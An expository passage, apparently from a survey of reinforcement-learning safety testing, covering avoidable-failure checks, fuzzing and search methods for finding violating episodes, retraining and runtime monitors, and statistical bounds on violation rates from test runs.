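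If both driving policies had faced the same 1,000 configurations, the tested agent would have failed 72 and the reference policy 25. The reference policy would then have completed at least 72 − 25 = 47 of the configurations that the tested agent failed, so at least 47 of the agent's failures would have been avoidable. The remaining failures, at most 25, might come from configurations that no policy could complete or from a weakness that both policies share.

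This check discards real defects mainly because of shared weaknesses. Two policies trained in the same simulator may both have seen too little heavy rain, and the check then treats a crash in the rain as invalid. A reference policy that never fails from random starts may still fail from the unusual ones that a search for failures produces. Kang and colleagues call their check conservative, and it is in the sense that it errs toward missing defects rather than reporting false ones.

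A comparison with a reference policy can still count an unavoidable failure as avoidable in two situations. If the environment is random and the runs use different keys, the reference policy may have been luckier. It may also have had better information. For example, a policy that receives the true position of a pedestrian hidden behind a van can brake early, but its success doesn't show that a policy using the tested car's cameras could have done the same.

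The verdict also depends on when the other policy takes over. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020) rewinds a simulated collision by one reaction time and reruns it with either different settings for the tested driving program or a separate policy trained to avoid collisions. If the rerun ends safely, the failure was avoidable. The rewind is short because an earlier restart could produce a completely different drive.

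Restarting an episode shortly before a failure can make the failure look unavoidable when it wasn't. If a car is following a lorry at 2 metres and the lorry brakes hard, the car may have no way to prevent a collision in the last second. Restarting ten seconds earlier would give another policy time to drop back, and the same collision would then count as avoidable. If a requirement covers the whole episode, the natural place to restart is the beginning. A late restart tests only whether the policy reacted properly once the danger was there.

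### Suites that test more than one policy

A tester can reduce the risk of a shared weakness by using more reference policies. Betten and colleagues used 15 policies on small versions of four Atari games and called a test case solvable if at least one policy passed it. They confirmed between about 40% and 90% of the cases as solvable, depending on the game and how they generated the cases. Because all their policies were strong players, they suspect that many of the other cases are unsolvable. This is a reasonable guess, but each unconfirmed case remains undecided until some policy passes it or someone proves that none can.

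They also counted a test as failed only if the game ended within its first ten steps. A policy that is already cornered at step ten and loses at step eleven passes, so in some of the cases they confirmed as solvable, a loss after step ten may be unavoidable.

The purpose of their work was to build suites that developers can use again. Most methods search for cases that defeat one particular policy, although developers usually train several and would have to repeat an expensive search for each. Betten and colleagues instead score each case by how many of m reference policies fail it:

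difficulty(x) = (number of policies that fail x) / m, or 0 if all m fail

With 15 policies, a case that 14 of them fail scores 14/15, the highest possible value, and a case that all 15 fail scores 0. The suite keeps the highest-scoring case of each type. A case's type depends on how much the policies' episodes differ and how confident the policies are in their actions at the start.

They then tried the suites on 20 other policies. In the ball game Breakout, on average only 23.5% of the 20 failed a solvable case that the original policy had failed, so most of these failures were specific to that policy. In Space Invaders the figure was 87.7%. Choosing cases by the difficulty score raised the failure rate in all four games, by about 5 to 17 percentage points when the cases came from an existing search method.

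Such a suite is useful for comparing policies and finding common weaknesses early. It is a poor basis for a final verdict on a new policy, because it favours cases that many policies fail and can miss a defect that only the new one has.

### Comparing a start with an easier one

A tester without a reference policy can compare the tested policy with itself. Eniser and colleagues use pairs of starting states, one easier than the other. On the highway, they make a state easier by removing a car ahead of the agent. If the policy gets through the heavier traffic but crashes in the lighter traffic, the crash was avoidable, because the driving that worked in the heavier traffic would also have worked in the lighter traffic. This is a form of metamorphic testing, which checks whether results on related inputs compare as they should when nobody knows the correct result for either one.

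The argument rests on an exact meaning of "easier". State t is easier than state s if, for every policy on s, there is a policy on t that succeeds under every key for which the first one succeeds. The lowest achievable failure probability on t is then no higher than on s. If the tested policy π fails more often on t than on s, it follows that

P\*(t) ≤ P\*(s) ≤ P(π, s) < P(π, t)

The policy therefore fails on test case t more often than necessary. Establishing this doesn't require knowing the best policy, or even how well it would perform.

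Eniser and colleagues take a state on which the policy failed and generate up to 500 harder versions of it. If the policy passes any of them under the same key, the original failure was avoidable. On the highway, this method found an average of 71.2 of the 79.8 avoidable failures identified by exact computation. A simpler rule, which checked whether the policy's first action differed between the original state and the harder one, correctly identified 40.3.

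The changes between versions have to be small. A policy that crashes in light traffic is unlikely to get through a traffic jam, so comparing the two would reveal nothing. The method also needs the policy to succeed sometimes. The drifting cart-pole policy described earlier is plainly defective, but it runs off the track every time, so it would produce no contradictions. Gross and colleagues point out that satisfying every metamorphic relation is necessary but not sufficient for a policy to be correct.

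The method produces false reports when the supposedly easier state is not easier. Gross and colleagues tried it on cart-pole by moving the pole's starting angle closer to vertical, and found more than 100 cases in which the policy balanced the original pole but failed with the more upright one. A smaller angle is easier if the pole and cart start at rest, but it may not be if the pole is already swinging. A pole that leans 10 degrees to the right and is swinging quickly to the left can slow down as it rises and come to rest near the top. The same swing from a vertical start carries the pole over to the left, perhaps too fast for the cart to catch it. A tester who changes only the angle therefore has to keep the starting speeds close to zero or check them separately.

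In a random environment, a single pair of runs may also mislead. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) run the policy N times on each state and report a defect only if the easier state earns less reward in all N pairs. With N = 5 and no ties, two equally good states would produce this result by chance once in 2⁵ = 32 comparisons. A larger N reduces these false reports, but it also makes the test miss more defects that appear in only some runs.

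### Changing a few of the policy's decisions

*Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for a safe policy close to the tested one. The distance between the tested policy π and an alternative π′ is the largest number of steps at which they choose different actions in any run of π′ from the starting state. If an alternative within distance r never reaches an unsafe state, the failure was avoidable. When r = 1, changing at most one decision per run is enough to avoid it.

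The search starts with an allowance of r changes. At each state it tries the available actions, deducting one from the allowance if an action differs from the tested policy's choice. It then examines every possible outcome of the action and backs up to try something else if any outcome leads to danger. A branch is safe if it reaches the goal or if it returns, without using more of the allowance, to a state the search is already examining, since the agent could repeat that loop forever without harm.

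A search with a small r can miss avoidable failures. Suppose a delivery robot circles a warehouse and takes one corner too fast on every lap. Correcting it requires changing one decision per lap, so if the robot never stops, no finite r is enough. If a search with r = 1 finds no way to avoid the failure, the policy may therefore still be at fault. Setting r to infinity removes this limit and gives an exact answer if the search finishes.

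On Jain and colleagues' benchmarks, which included a version of cart-pole, the unlimited search usually confirmed avoidable failures within a fraction of a second. The limited searches, which they had expected to need less computation, were no faster at this and confirmed far fewer. The limited searches did help in some cases where no safe alternative existed, because they had fewer alternatives to rule out. A small r also helps with repair, since a failure that one changed decision can prevent may be easier to fix than one that requires different behaviour throughout.

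The same search can find the decision that made the failure unavoidable. If a car accelerates towards a wall, a safe alternative may exist at every earlier state, including one 27 steps before, when the car turned a corner, but turning the corner was not necessarily a mistake. Jain and colleagues work backwards along the episode to find a decision that takes the agent from a state with a safe alternative to one without. The unlimited search found at least one such decision in 86% of the unsafe episodes, and usually only one. This handles the tailgating car better than a fixed rewind does, because the search goes back as far as necessary.

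The method requires a model that lists every possible outcome of every action, which a simulator that returns one outcome at a time doesn't provide. It also counts a state as safe only if some policy avoids danger under every outcome, however improbable. If a pedestrian might step in front of the car whatever the driver does, no policy can meet this standard. The method then reports no defect even in a policy that drives at twice the speed limit and hits pedestrians far more often than necessary. Comparing P with P\* would identify that policy as defective.

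### Training a challenger on the test records

*Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to obtain a second policy without a second full round of training. The method records everything the tested agent does during safety testing and trains the second policy, the challenger, on those recordings alone, without further use of the simulator. It then runs both policies from the same starting states and reports a defect wherever the challenger earns more reward. The paper calls the method self-referential because the standard comes from the tested agent's own behaviour.

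The challenger doesn't have to be better overall. In cart-pole, the tested agent and the most effective type of challenger had nearly the same average reward, 495.7 and 496.0 out of 500. Even so, two hours of searching found an average of 105.6 starting states from which the challenger did better.

These verdicts are based on reward, so they can flag safe behavior as a defect or miss unsafe behavior. If the challenger earns more reward by ignoring stop signs, the method reports the law-abiding car as defective. If both cars ignore the signs and earn the same reward, it reports nothing. A tester concerned with compliance could keep the challenger but compare pass-or-fail verdicts instead of rewards.

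In a further experiment, He and colleagues retrained each tested agent on the episodes in which the challenger had won, then reran it from the starts that had previously led to safety failures. In cart-pole, where a failure meant the pole tilted too far or the cart left the track, the average number of failures fell from 77.4 to 0. For a one-legged hopping robot, it fell from 154.4 to 40. These environments were deterministic, so if the retrained agent passed from a start, the original failure there had been avoidable. The remaining 40 failures could be due to starts from which no policy could succeed or to defects that the retraining didn't fix.

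The challenger can learn only from what the safety tests recorded. If those tests never visited part of the environment, the challenger may be as weak there as the tested agent, and defects there go unnoticed. He and colleagues therefore describe their counts as a "sound-but-not-complete lower bound". Soundness is less certain in random environments, where they run each policy five times from each start and apply a statistical test at the 5% level. Even if the two policies were equally good everywhere, the test could flag up to one start in twenty by chance.

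### When an unavoidable violation still counts

Nishiyama and colleagues regard unavoidable collisions as a feature of the environment and as probably irrelevant to the design of the driving program. This is right for someone improving the program, since no change to it would prevent them. But these collisions still matter to someone deciding whether to put the car on the road, because the car would still crash.

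Suppose a tester draws 1,000 starting states from the conditions in which a car will operate. The tested policy violates its requirement in 30 of them, and a reference policy passes 12 of those 30. The developers have at least 12 defects to work on. The estimated violation rate, which is compared with the limit on the probability of violation, is still 3%. If the other 18 violations are unavoidable, retraining cannot bring the rate on these starts below 1.8%. Reducing it further would require changing the car, for example by fitting better brakes, or keeping it away from the conditions that cause the violations, such as icy roads.

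The same distinction applies when outcomes are random. If the best possible policy crashes with probability 0.20 from some state and the tested policy with probability 0.21, the tested policy's defect adds only 0.01 to the crash probability, so fixing it would make the car only slightly safer in that state.

A violation from a state that could never occur is not a reason to reject the policy or its deployment. A tester can therefore discard such start states. An estimate of how often the system will violate its requirement should still include states that can occur, even if no policy could avoid a violation from them. Kang and colleagues reasonably left out crashes that their reference policies could not avoid, because they were comparing methods of finding defects. Leaving the same crashes out of a safety estimate would make the car look safer than it is.

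## Searching for episodes that violate a requirement

A tester who can judge any episode still has to decide which starting states to try. Even cart-pole has four continuous variables, so nobody can run the policy from every starting state. The simplest choice is to draw them at random, which works well if the simulator is fast. In 12 hours of random testing, Kang and colleagues completed about 627,000 episodes of mountain car but only about 2,400 in CARLA, a detailed simulator of city driving, because each CARLA episode took about 18 seconds.

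Suppose a policy fails from one start in 10,000. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n random episodes is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

A tester who runs 627,000 episodes should expect about 63 failures, while one who runs 2,400 has about a 21% chance of seeing any.

Falsification means searching for an episode that violates a requirement, using the results of earlier episodes to choose later ones. The search needs some sign that it is getting closer to a violation. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) points out that a pass-or-fail verdict doesn't provide one. A car that clears a wall by a centimetre passes just like one that clears it by ten metres. The STL margin would distinguish the two cars, but most of the methods described here use other signals, such as a low reward.

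### How STARLA builds its episodes

Zolfagharian and colleagues published an early method of this kind, called STARLA, in 2023. It is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of whole episodes and repeatedly combines and alters the most promising ones. STARLA works only for agents that choose from a fixed list of actions. It needs some recorded training episodes and the agent's rating of each action, but not the network's weights.

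The initial population consists of ordinary runs of the agent from random starting states, 1,500 of them in the main experiments. STARLA will later cut these episodes up and join the pieces, so it has to know which states are similar enough to serve as joints. It decides this from the agent's Q-values. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. Two states s₁ and s₂ belong to the same group if, for every action a,

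⌈Q(s₁, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a) / d⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and d sets how coarse the groups are. With d = 1, the value used for cart-pole, a state's ratings of 40.3 for pushing left and 41.8 for pushing right round to 41 and 42. Ratings of 40.9 and 41.1 round to the same pair, so a state with those ratings is in the same group.

Zolfagharian and colleagues say that the agent chooses the same action throughout a group, but rounding doesn't guarantee this. If the ratings for pushing left and right are 40.3 and 40.8 in one state and 40.8 and 40.3 in another, all four round up to 41, so the two states fall in the same group. Yet the agent pushes right in the first state and left in the second.

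STARLA ranks the episodes by three fitness functions, each of which it tries to minimise. The simplest is the episode's total reward, since an agent that is doing badly may be close to an accident. In cart-pole, low reward is an uncertain sign of an accident, because dropping the pole early also earns very little.

The next fitness function is 1 minus the estimated probability that the episode contains a functional fault, meaning a violated requirement. The estimate comes from a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its input records only which groups of states the episode visits, not their order. For cart-pole, Zolfagharian and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on 2,111 episodes, of which 733 contained a fault. Most of the episodes came from the random runs, and 611 came from the agent's training. They favored late training episodes because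 the agent then behaved more like the finished policy. On episodes held back for testing, 97% of those flagged by the classifier were faulty, and it flagged 97% of the faulty ones.

The last fitness function measures how decided the agent is. At each step, STARLA subtracts the probability of the agent's second choice from that of its first, and it averages the differences over the episode:

certainty = mean over all steps of [P(chosen action) − P(next most likely action)]

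If the agent gives pushing left a probability of 0.51 and pushing right 0.49, the difference is only 0.02, so a slight change in the state could reverse the decision. Episodes with such close decisions are useful to the search because small changes to them can lead to states it has not yet explored.

STARLA creates new candidates with two operations. In crossover, it cuts an episode at a random step, looks for another episode that passes through a state in the same group, and swaps their endings. Suppose that in one episode the cart drifts to the right, reaches a state at step 60 and recovers. In another episode, the cart passes through a state in the same group at step 40 and runs off the track at step 90. Joining the first 59 steps of the first episode to the second episode from step 40 onward gives an episode in which a previously safe start leads off the track. STARLA does not run this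 new episode during the search, to save simulation time.

Mutation is rarer and does use the simulator. STARLA picks a step, slightly changes the cart's position or velocity or the pole's angle, and lets the agent continue from there. In cart-pole, there were about 128 mutations per search.

After each round, the search keeps the episodes that score best on each fitness function separately, without seeking compromises among the functions. It also archives every episode that passes at least one function's threshold, such as a predicted fault probability of 95%. The search stops after at most ten rounds.

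STARLA then checks whether the agent would really produce each archived episode. It sets the simulator to the episode's starting state and runs the agent. If the agent chooses an action other than the recorded one, STARLA gives the agent the recorded state instead of the simulator's current state. If the agent then chooses the recorded action, the replay continues. Otherwise, STARLA discards the episode. Only replayed episodes that violate the requirement count as faults.

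### The trial against random testing

Zolfagharian and colleagues ran STARLA 20 times on each of two tasks and compared it with random testing that used the same number of episodes. They counted the episodes in two ways. The smaller count leaves out the 1,500 initial random runs, as if the tester had received them from whoever trained the agent. The larger count includes those runs, and the faults in them are included in the results.

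| Task | Episodes | Faulty episodes, STARLA | Faulty episodes, random testing | Fault rate in random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | 33% |
| Cart-pole, initial runs included | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | 33% |
| Mountain car | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | 13% |
| Mountain car, initial runs included | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | 13% |

STARLA found more faults in every comparison, by 32% and 19% at the smaller budgets and by 25% and 11% at the larger ones. These differences are statistically significant but modest.

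The high fault rates in the last column limit what the trial can show about falsification. A tester who starts the cart at random needs about three episodes on average to see the first violation at a fault rate of 33%, and about eight at 13%. Random testing is therefore enough to establish that these policies violate their requirements, without a genetic algorithm. The trial tested whether STARLA could collect more examples of common faults, not whether it could find a rare one.

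Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that faults were frequent. They attribute this to standard reward functions that do little to discourage faults, and they expect far fewer in real systems. They also say that random testing might do better where simulation is fast.

STARLA would be more useful if faults were rare, but its task would also be harder, because its classifier learns from examples of failure. If one start in 10,000 led to a fault, 1,500 random runs would contain 0.15 faults on average. The classifier would depend almost entirely on failures from training, when the agent was still exploring and had not yet learned its final policy.

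Even with plenty of examples, the classifier was less accurate in the search than on recorded episodes. In mountain car, 99% of the recorded episodes it flagged were faulty. STARLA proposed an average of 2,809 likely faults per search, but at most 466 of them, or about one in six, proved real when replayed. This is probably partly because some of the proposals were in the archive for low reward or low certainty, and partly because the classifier was trained on real episodes but applied to spliced ones.

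The faults can still help a developer understand the policy. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained decision trees to separate faulty from fault-free episodes and extracted rules from the trees. One cart-pole rule describes a cart close to the right-hand limit with the pole leaning strongly to the right. The agent then pushes right to keep the pole up, because its reward depends on nothing else, and the cart crosses the limit. They explain that the agent has no other choice, but their requirement permits the pole to fall, so pushing left might have ended the episode without a violation.

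### Faults that depend on a perturbation

STARLA is meant to test compliance, but some of the faults it reports may occur only because the tester interfered. Suppose the cart is 2.2 units to the right of the centre during a replay, but STARLA shows the agent a recorded state in which it is at 1.9. The agent pushes right, as scripted, and the cart leaves the track. With a correct reading, the agent might have pushed left. The episode is evidence about how well the policy tolerates sensor error, but it doesn't show that the policy violates the requirement under nominal conditions.

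Zolfagharian and colleagues defend the substitution by arguing that real sensors are imperfect, that the environment is random and that the substituted states are close to the true ones. The argument from randomness is weak for these two tasks because the standard simulators add no randomness after the start. To show closeness, they report that 94% of the substitutions in cart-pole and 99% in mountain car had a cosine distance below 0.25. Cosine distance compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their size. If a cart's position changes from 1 unit to 2, and its velocity and both pole readings also double, the cosine distance between the two states is zero. A low distance therefore doesn't show that the error was as small as a real sensor's. Zolfagharian and colleagues describe the departures that lead to substitutions as infrequent, but they don't count the faults that depended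 on a substitution.

Mutation raises a similar question, and the answer depends on what the mutation changes. If it moves the cart itself, the agent still receives correct readings afterwards, so a tester can treat the new position as the starting state of a new test case and ask, as for any other start, whether it could occur. If the mutation changes only the reading, as with simulated dust on a camera lens, the agent is acting on false information, and any violation should be grouped with those caused by sensor errors.

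A perturbation can thus be a way to search for violations or the thing a test measures. In a search, a tester might move the starting state from 0.10 to 0.12 units, hoping to find a worse episode. The simulator then runs normally, and a violation from the new start counts against the policy just as one from a random start would. In a robustness test, the disturbance acts during the episode, and the test measures its effect. STARLA's substitutions also act during the episode, but they have no stated budget, and nobody measures their effect.

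The tester can check whether a fault depends on errors in the agent's readings by replaying the reported episode once from the same start, with true readings throughout. If the cart still leaves the track, the policy violates its requirement even without those errors. If it doesn't, the tester should record the fault together with the size of the error that produced it.

### Sensitivity, novelty and dead ends

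Later methods mostly search over starting states and run every candidate, so they avoid STARLA's problem with scripted episodes. Several of them use fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program large numbers of automatically varied inputs. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2022) introduced one of the best known in *MDPFuzz*. It keeps a pool of starting states and gives each one a sensitivity:

sensitivity(s) = | reward from s − reward from s + Δs |

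Δs is a small random change. MDPFuzz uses sensitivity only to steer the search, although it resembles a robustness measurement. A start with a sensitivity of 30 is three times as likely to be chosen next as one with a sensitivity of 10. MDPFuzz changes the chosen start slightly, runs the agent from the result and records any failure. If the agent doesn't fail, the changed start joins the pool if the agent earned less reward from it than from the original or went through an unfamiliar sequence of states.

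Judging familiarity requires a statistical model of all the sequences seen so far. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) tested whether this model was worth including. They found serious errors in the original MDPFuzz code. In one task, the program stored references to states that kept changing as the simulation ran, so the pool filled with final states instead of starting ones. They then reimplemented the method and ran it on seven tasks with and without the familiarity model. The version without it found at least as many faults in every task, and 175% more in an aircraft collision-avoidance task.

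Both versions beat random testing in six of the seven tasks. The exception was a simulated moon landing, where the policy failed from only about 0.5% of starts, the lowest rate of the seven. Mazouni and colleagues checked four million starts and found that the failures were clustered, not spread evenly as they had suspected. A search can't exploit evenly spread failures, but it should have been able to exploit these clusters, and MDPFuzz did not.

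*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents CureFuzz, which takes a different approach to novelty, using two small neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to imitate its outputs on the states seen so far. The imitation is good on familiar states, so a large error indicates a new state. CureFuzz prioritizes starting states that are novel, earn little reward or lead to a very different final state after a small change. The paper calls this last quantity "robustness", although a high score means a small change has a large effect. On BipedalWalker, a two-legged walking robot, CureFuzz found 658 crashes in 12 hours, compared with 126 for MDPFuzz. The comparison didn't include random testing.

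Finding many faults is less useful if they are all the same. In their paper on fault diversity, Mazouni and colleagues therefore use quality-diversity search, which looks for the worst result within each of many kinds of behaviour. For the moon landing, they describe behaviour by where the craft first touches the ground and how fast it is descending, and they divide these two quantities into a 50-by-50 grid. The MAP-Elites algorithm keeps the lowest-reward start found for each cell and creates new starts by altering the ones it has kept.

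With 5,000 tests on the moon landing, MAP-Elites found up to 206% more faults than random testing, while MDPFuzz again only matched random testing. The faults MAP-Elites found also filled 189% more cells of the grid, but the craft's final states in failed episodes were up to 30% closer together, so by that measure the faults were less varied. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft touched down in many different places and then slid into the same ridge. These count as many faults if the developer needs to repair the approach, but as one if the developer needs to repair the slide. MAP-Elites also found 30% more faults than random testing on the walking robot and up to 12% more on a taxi task, but these faults covered no more kinds of behaviour.

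All these searches depend on the policy they test. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Córdoba and colleagues (2022) describe a way to find dangerous situations without using the policy. Their program looks for a sequence of actions that completes the task, here a level of the video game Super Mario Bros. When it reaches a dead end, such as a pit that Mario can no longer avoid, it goes back and tries another action. They call the states it has to return to "boundary states" and build safety tests that start the agent near them.

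If the successful run continues from a boundary state to finish the level, that state had a safe way out. In a deterministic game, a policy that later fails from that state could therefore have avoided the failure. The suite can also test several policies, but it covers only dangers close to the route the program happened to find. Zolfagharian and colleagues add that trying every action from many states takes a lot of computation when there are many actions.

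### Six methods under the same time limit

The papers that introduced these methods used different tasks, settings and baselines, so their results are hard to compare. Kang and colleagues ran five fuzzers and random testing for 12 hours each on the same hardware and repeated every experiment five times. Three of the fuzzers were CureFuzz, the version of MDPFuzz that followed the replication study, and a quality-diversity method they call QDFuzz. The other two were G-Model, which trains a generative model to produce unusual starts, and SeqDivFuzz, which cuts an episode short if it resembles earlier ones. They did not test STARLA, which could not have run on the walking robot without changes because that agent's actions are continuous.

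The table gives the average number of unique crashes, counting only those that a separate reference policy avoided. Two crashes count as different if either the start or the path differs, so even very similar crashes can be counted separately.

| Method | Mountain car | Walking robot | City driving | Episodes run, walking robot | Crashes per 100 episodes, walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
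| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 444,764 | 1.8 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 359,301 | 3.3 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 87,379 | 1.1 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 100,906 | 1.0 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 7,413 | 1.3 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 131,919 | 5.6 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in all three environments, but led by only 2% in mountain car. Random testing came second in mountain car and on the walking robot, ahead of four methods designed to improve on it. It benefited from its speed, running 60 episodes of the walking robot in the time SeqDivFuzz took to run one.

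The result also reverses the earlier comparison, in which CureFuzz found five times as many crashes as MDPFuzz on the same robot. The revised version of MDPFuzz probably explains part of the reversal. CureFuzz also discards starts aggressively, and it stopped when it ran out of them before the 12 hours were over. It began with 1,000 starts and found exactly 1,000 crashes in every repetition, which suggests that it dropped each start after one crash.

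A limit on time rewards methods that do little thinking between episodes. If each episode were expensive, the last column would matter more. At QDFuzz's 131,919 episodes, random testing would have found about 2,400 crashes at its average rate and MDPFuzz about 4,400, compared with QDFuzz's 7,330. (For a guided search, such a rate doesn't estimate how often the policy would fail in use, because the search favours dangerous starts.)

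A guided search should help most in city driving, where MDPFuzz found 85% more crashes than random testing. But over the five repetitions, the standard deviation of its results was 55% of the mean, compared with 4.5% for random testing, so a developer who ran it only once could not count on that advantage.

The crashes that MDPFuzz found in city driving were also much alike. Kang and colleagues clustered the crash episodes by how the car moved. MDPFuzz's 291 crashes formed two clusters, probably the fewest the clustering algorithm can report, while random testing's 157 formed about six and G-Model's 188 about ten. Clustering the episodes by their starts instead ranks the methods differently. On the walking robot, SeqDivFuzz's few crashes came from an average of eight clusters of starts, four times as many as for any other method. The robot's movements formed only two clusters, however, so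 varied starts can evidently lead to the same kind of fall.

Almost every start that led to a crash was found by only one method. Kang and colleagues conclude that the methods explore different regions and that testers should combine them, for example by pairing MDPFuzz with QDFuzz. The differences in diversity are a good reason to combine them. The low overlap is weaker evidence, because two runs of the same method might also share few starts in an environment with dozens of variables.

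### Using the failures that a search finds

Developers usually want to repair a policy as well as test it. Kang and colleagues retrained the walking robot's policy on a mixture of 10,000 steps from episodes that ended in crashes and 90,000 ordinary steps. They did this separately with the crashes from each method, then searched each new policy for another 12 hours.

After the policy was retrained on the crashes QDFuzz had found, QDFuzz found 1,414 crashes, down from 2,418 in the baseline run for this experiment. This 41.5% reduction was the largest of the six. However, the policy's failure rate on 1,000 random configurations set aside for checking rose from 1.6% to 1.9%. Retraining fixed 12 of the original 16 failures but introduced 15 new ones. The net increase of three failures could be due to chance, but it does not suggest that retraining made the policy safer. MDPFuzz also found 31%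 more crashes in the retrained policy than in the original.

Only the crashes from SeqDivFuzz helped against every method, even though there were just 85 or so. The reductions ranged from 2% to 79.5%, and the failure rate on random configurations stayed at 1.6%. Kang and colleagues attribute the broad benefit to the variety of the crashes. A developer should test a repair with random starts and with a different search from the one that supplied the training data.

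Crashes can also be used to train a monitor that warns of danger while the agent runs. In his doctoral thesis, *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, Zolfagharian (2024) pairs STARLA with such a monitor because testing cannot be guaranteed to find every violation beforehand. Kang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise an impending fall from 25 steps of the robot's observations and actions. It was 93% to 100% accurate even on crashes from methods absent from its training data, and it usually raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of safe sequences.

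The monitor's high accuracy doesn't show that its warning would come in time to prevent a fall, because the crash examples were the last 25 steps before the robot fell, when it may already have been toppling. False alarms also accumulate over an episode. A 300-step episode contains twelve separate 25-step sequences. If each safe sequence has a 0.24% chance of a false alarm, a typical rate in the experiment, and errors are independent, the monitor would go off at least once in about 2.8% of safe episodes. The policy failed in only 1.6% of random episodes, so most episodes with an alarm would be safe.

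## What a set of test episodes shows about compliance

Testing produces a list of episodes, each marked as a pass or a violation. What the list shows depends on how the tester chose the episodes. If the requirement is that the cart must never leave the track, a single episode in which it does shows that the policy violates the requirement, provided that the episode's starting state can occur and the sensors read correctly. This is true whether the tester found the episode by luck or with a genetic algorithm.

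A set of test episodes without violations is harder to interpret. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that testing alone cannot rule out failures that occur only under rare conditions. If the tester drew the starting states at random, the passes at least give a likely upper limit on how often the policy fails. If a guided search chose them, the policy may be safe or the search may have missed the failures, so the result is evidence of safety only if the tester can say which situations the search covered.

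### The bound from clean episodes

Let p be the probability that an episode violates the requirement when the tester draws its start at random from the operating conditions. If the episodes are independent, n of them all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester then asks which values of p would make such a clean run unlikely, with 5% as the usual cut-off. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

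p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this type of bound to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who formalised it in 1983.

It takes 299 episodes without a violation to claim that the violation probability is below 1%, and 2,995 to claim that it is below 0.1%. According to *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023), researchers commonly run a trained policy about 200 times and report its average reward. Even if all 200 runs were safe, they would only support an upper bound of 1.5% on the violation probability.

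If the tester sees k violations, the bound is the value of p at which k or fewer would occur with probability 5%. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound. With one violation, the tester needs 473 episodes to stay below 1%, because at p = 0.01

0.99⁴⁷³ + 473 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁷² ≈ 0.0498

The first term is the probability of no violation and the second is the probability of exactly one.

A policy that violates its requirement in at least 1% of episodes has less than a 5% chance of completing 299 episodes without a violation, so the test catches such a policy more than 95% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that a policy that passed has a violation rate below 1%. That probability also depends on how common such low rates are among similar policies.

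Kaur, writing about safety tests of language models, examines how well a test with no failures distinguishes between two possible failure rates. A run of 520 trials without a failure is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. A test of this size is therefore informative about common failures but nearly useless for distinguishing between two very low failure rates.

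The formula also requires n to be the number of independent draws, which can be smaller than the number of runs. Suppose a tester picks ten random starts for cart-pole and runs each one 30 times. If neither the simulator nor the policy adds randomness after the start, the 300 episodes count as only ten tests, and the bound is 26% instead of 1%. Repeated attempts by a language-model agent at one task raise a similar problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a reported failure rate of 0% cannot be interpreted without the number of trials and the rule for sampling them.

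### Several claims, early stopping and repairs

The 5% risk of error applies to each claim separately, so the chance that at least one is wrong grows with the number of claims. With five requirements and a separate 95% bound for each, it could be as high as 25%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the claims, which leaves a 1% risk for each requirement. The number of clean episodes needed then rises from 299 to 459, though the same episodes can be used for all five.

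The tester can avoid the correction by counting an episode as failed if it violates any of the five requirements. Then 299 episodes without a failure are again enough. Separate bounds make sense when the limits differ, for instance 0.1% for collisions and 5% for harsh braking.

In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) describe a test that a policy would have passed without a correction for multiple tests. The policy drove a simulated car to a goal. An episode failed if the car didn't complete the task or its safety cost exceeded 100, and the failure probability had to be at most 5%. The car failed in 4.60% of 10,000 episodes without noise. Because they also tested the policy under eight combinations of noise, they divided their 10% risk of error by nine. This put the upper bound on the failure probability at 5.10%, just over the limit. Without the correction, the bound would have been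 about 4.9%. The policy would also have passed if only safety cost had counted, since the corrected bound for that was 3.41%.

Stopping early can also distort the result. Suppose a tester plans to accept a policy after 299 clean episodes, but one violation occurs, so the tester continues to 473 episodes and accepts the policy if there are no more. Each rule alone has a 5% risk of accepting a policy whose true violation probability is 1%, but using both gives a bad policy two chances to pass. That policy has a 5.0% chance of passing the first check and a 2.6% chance of failing the first but passing the second, for a total risk of 7.6%. If the tester wants both checks, the simplest remedy is to give each a risk of 2.5%, which raises the first from 299 episodes to 368.

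GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by adding episodes only while the policy still has a realistic chance of passing. This is safe if it means abandoning a hopeless policy early, such as stopping at the first violation when the plan allows none. It isn't safe to keep adding episodes until the bound happens to fall below the limit.

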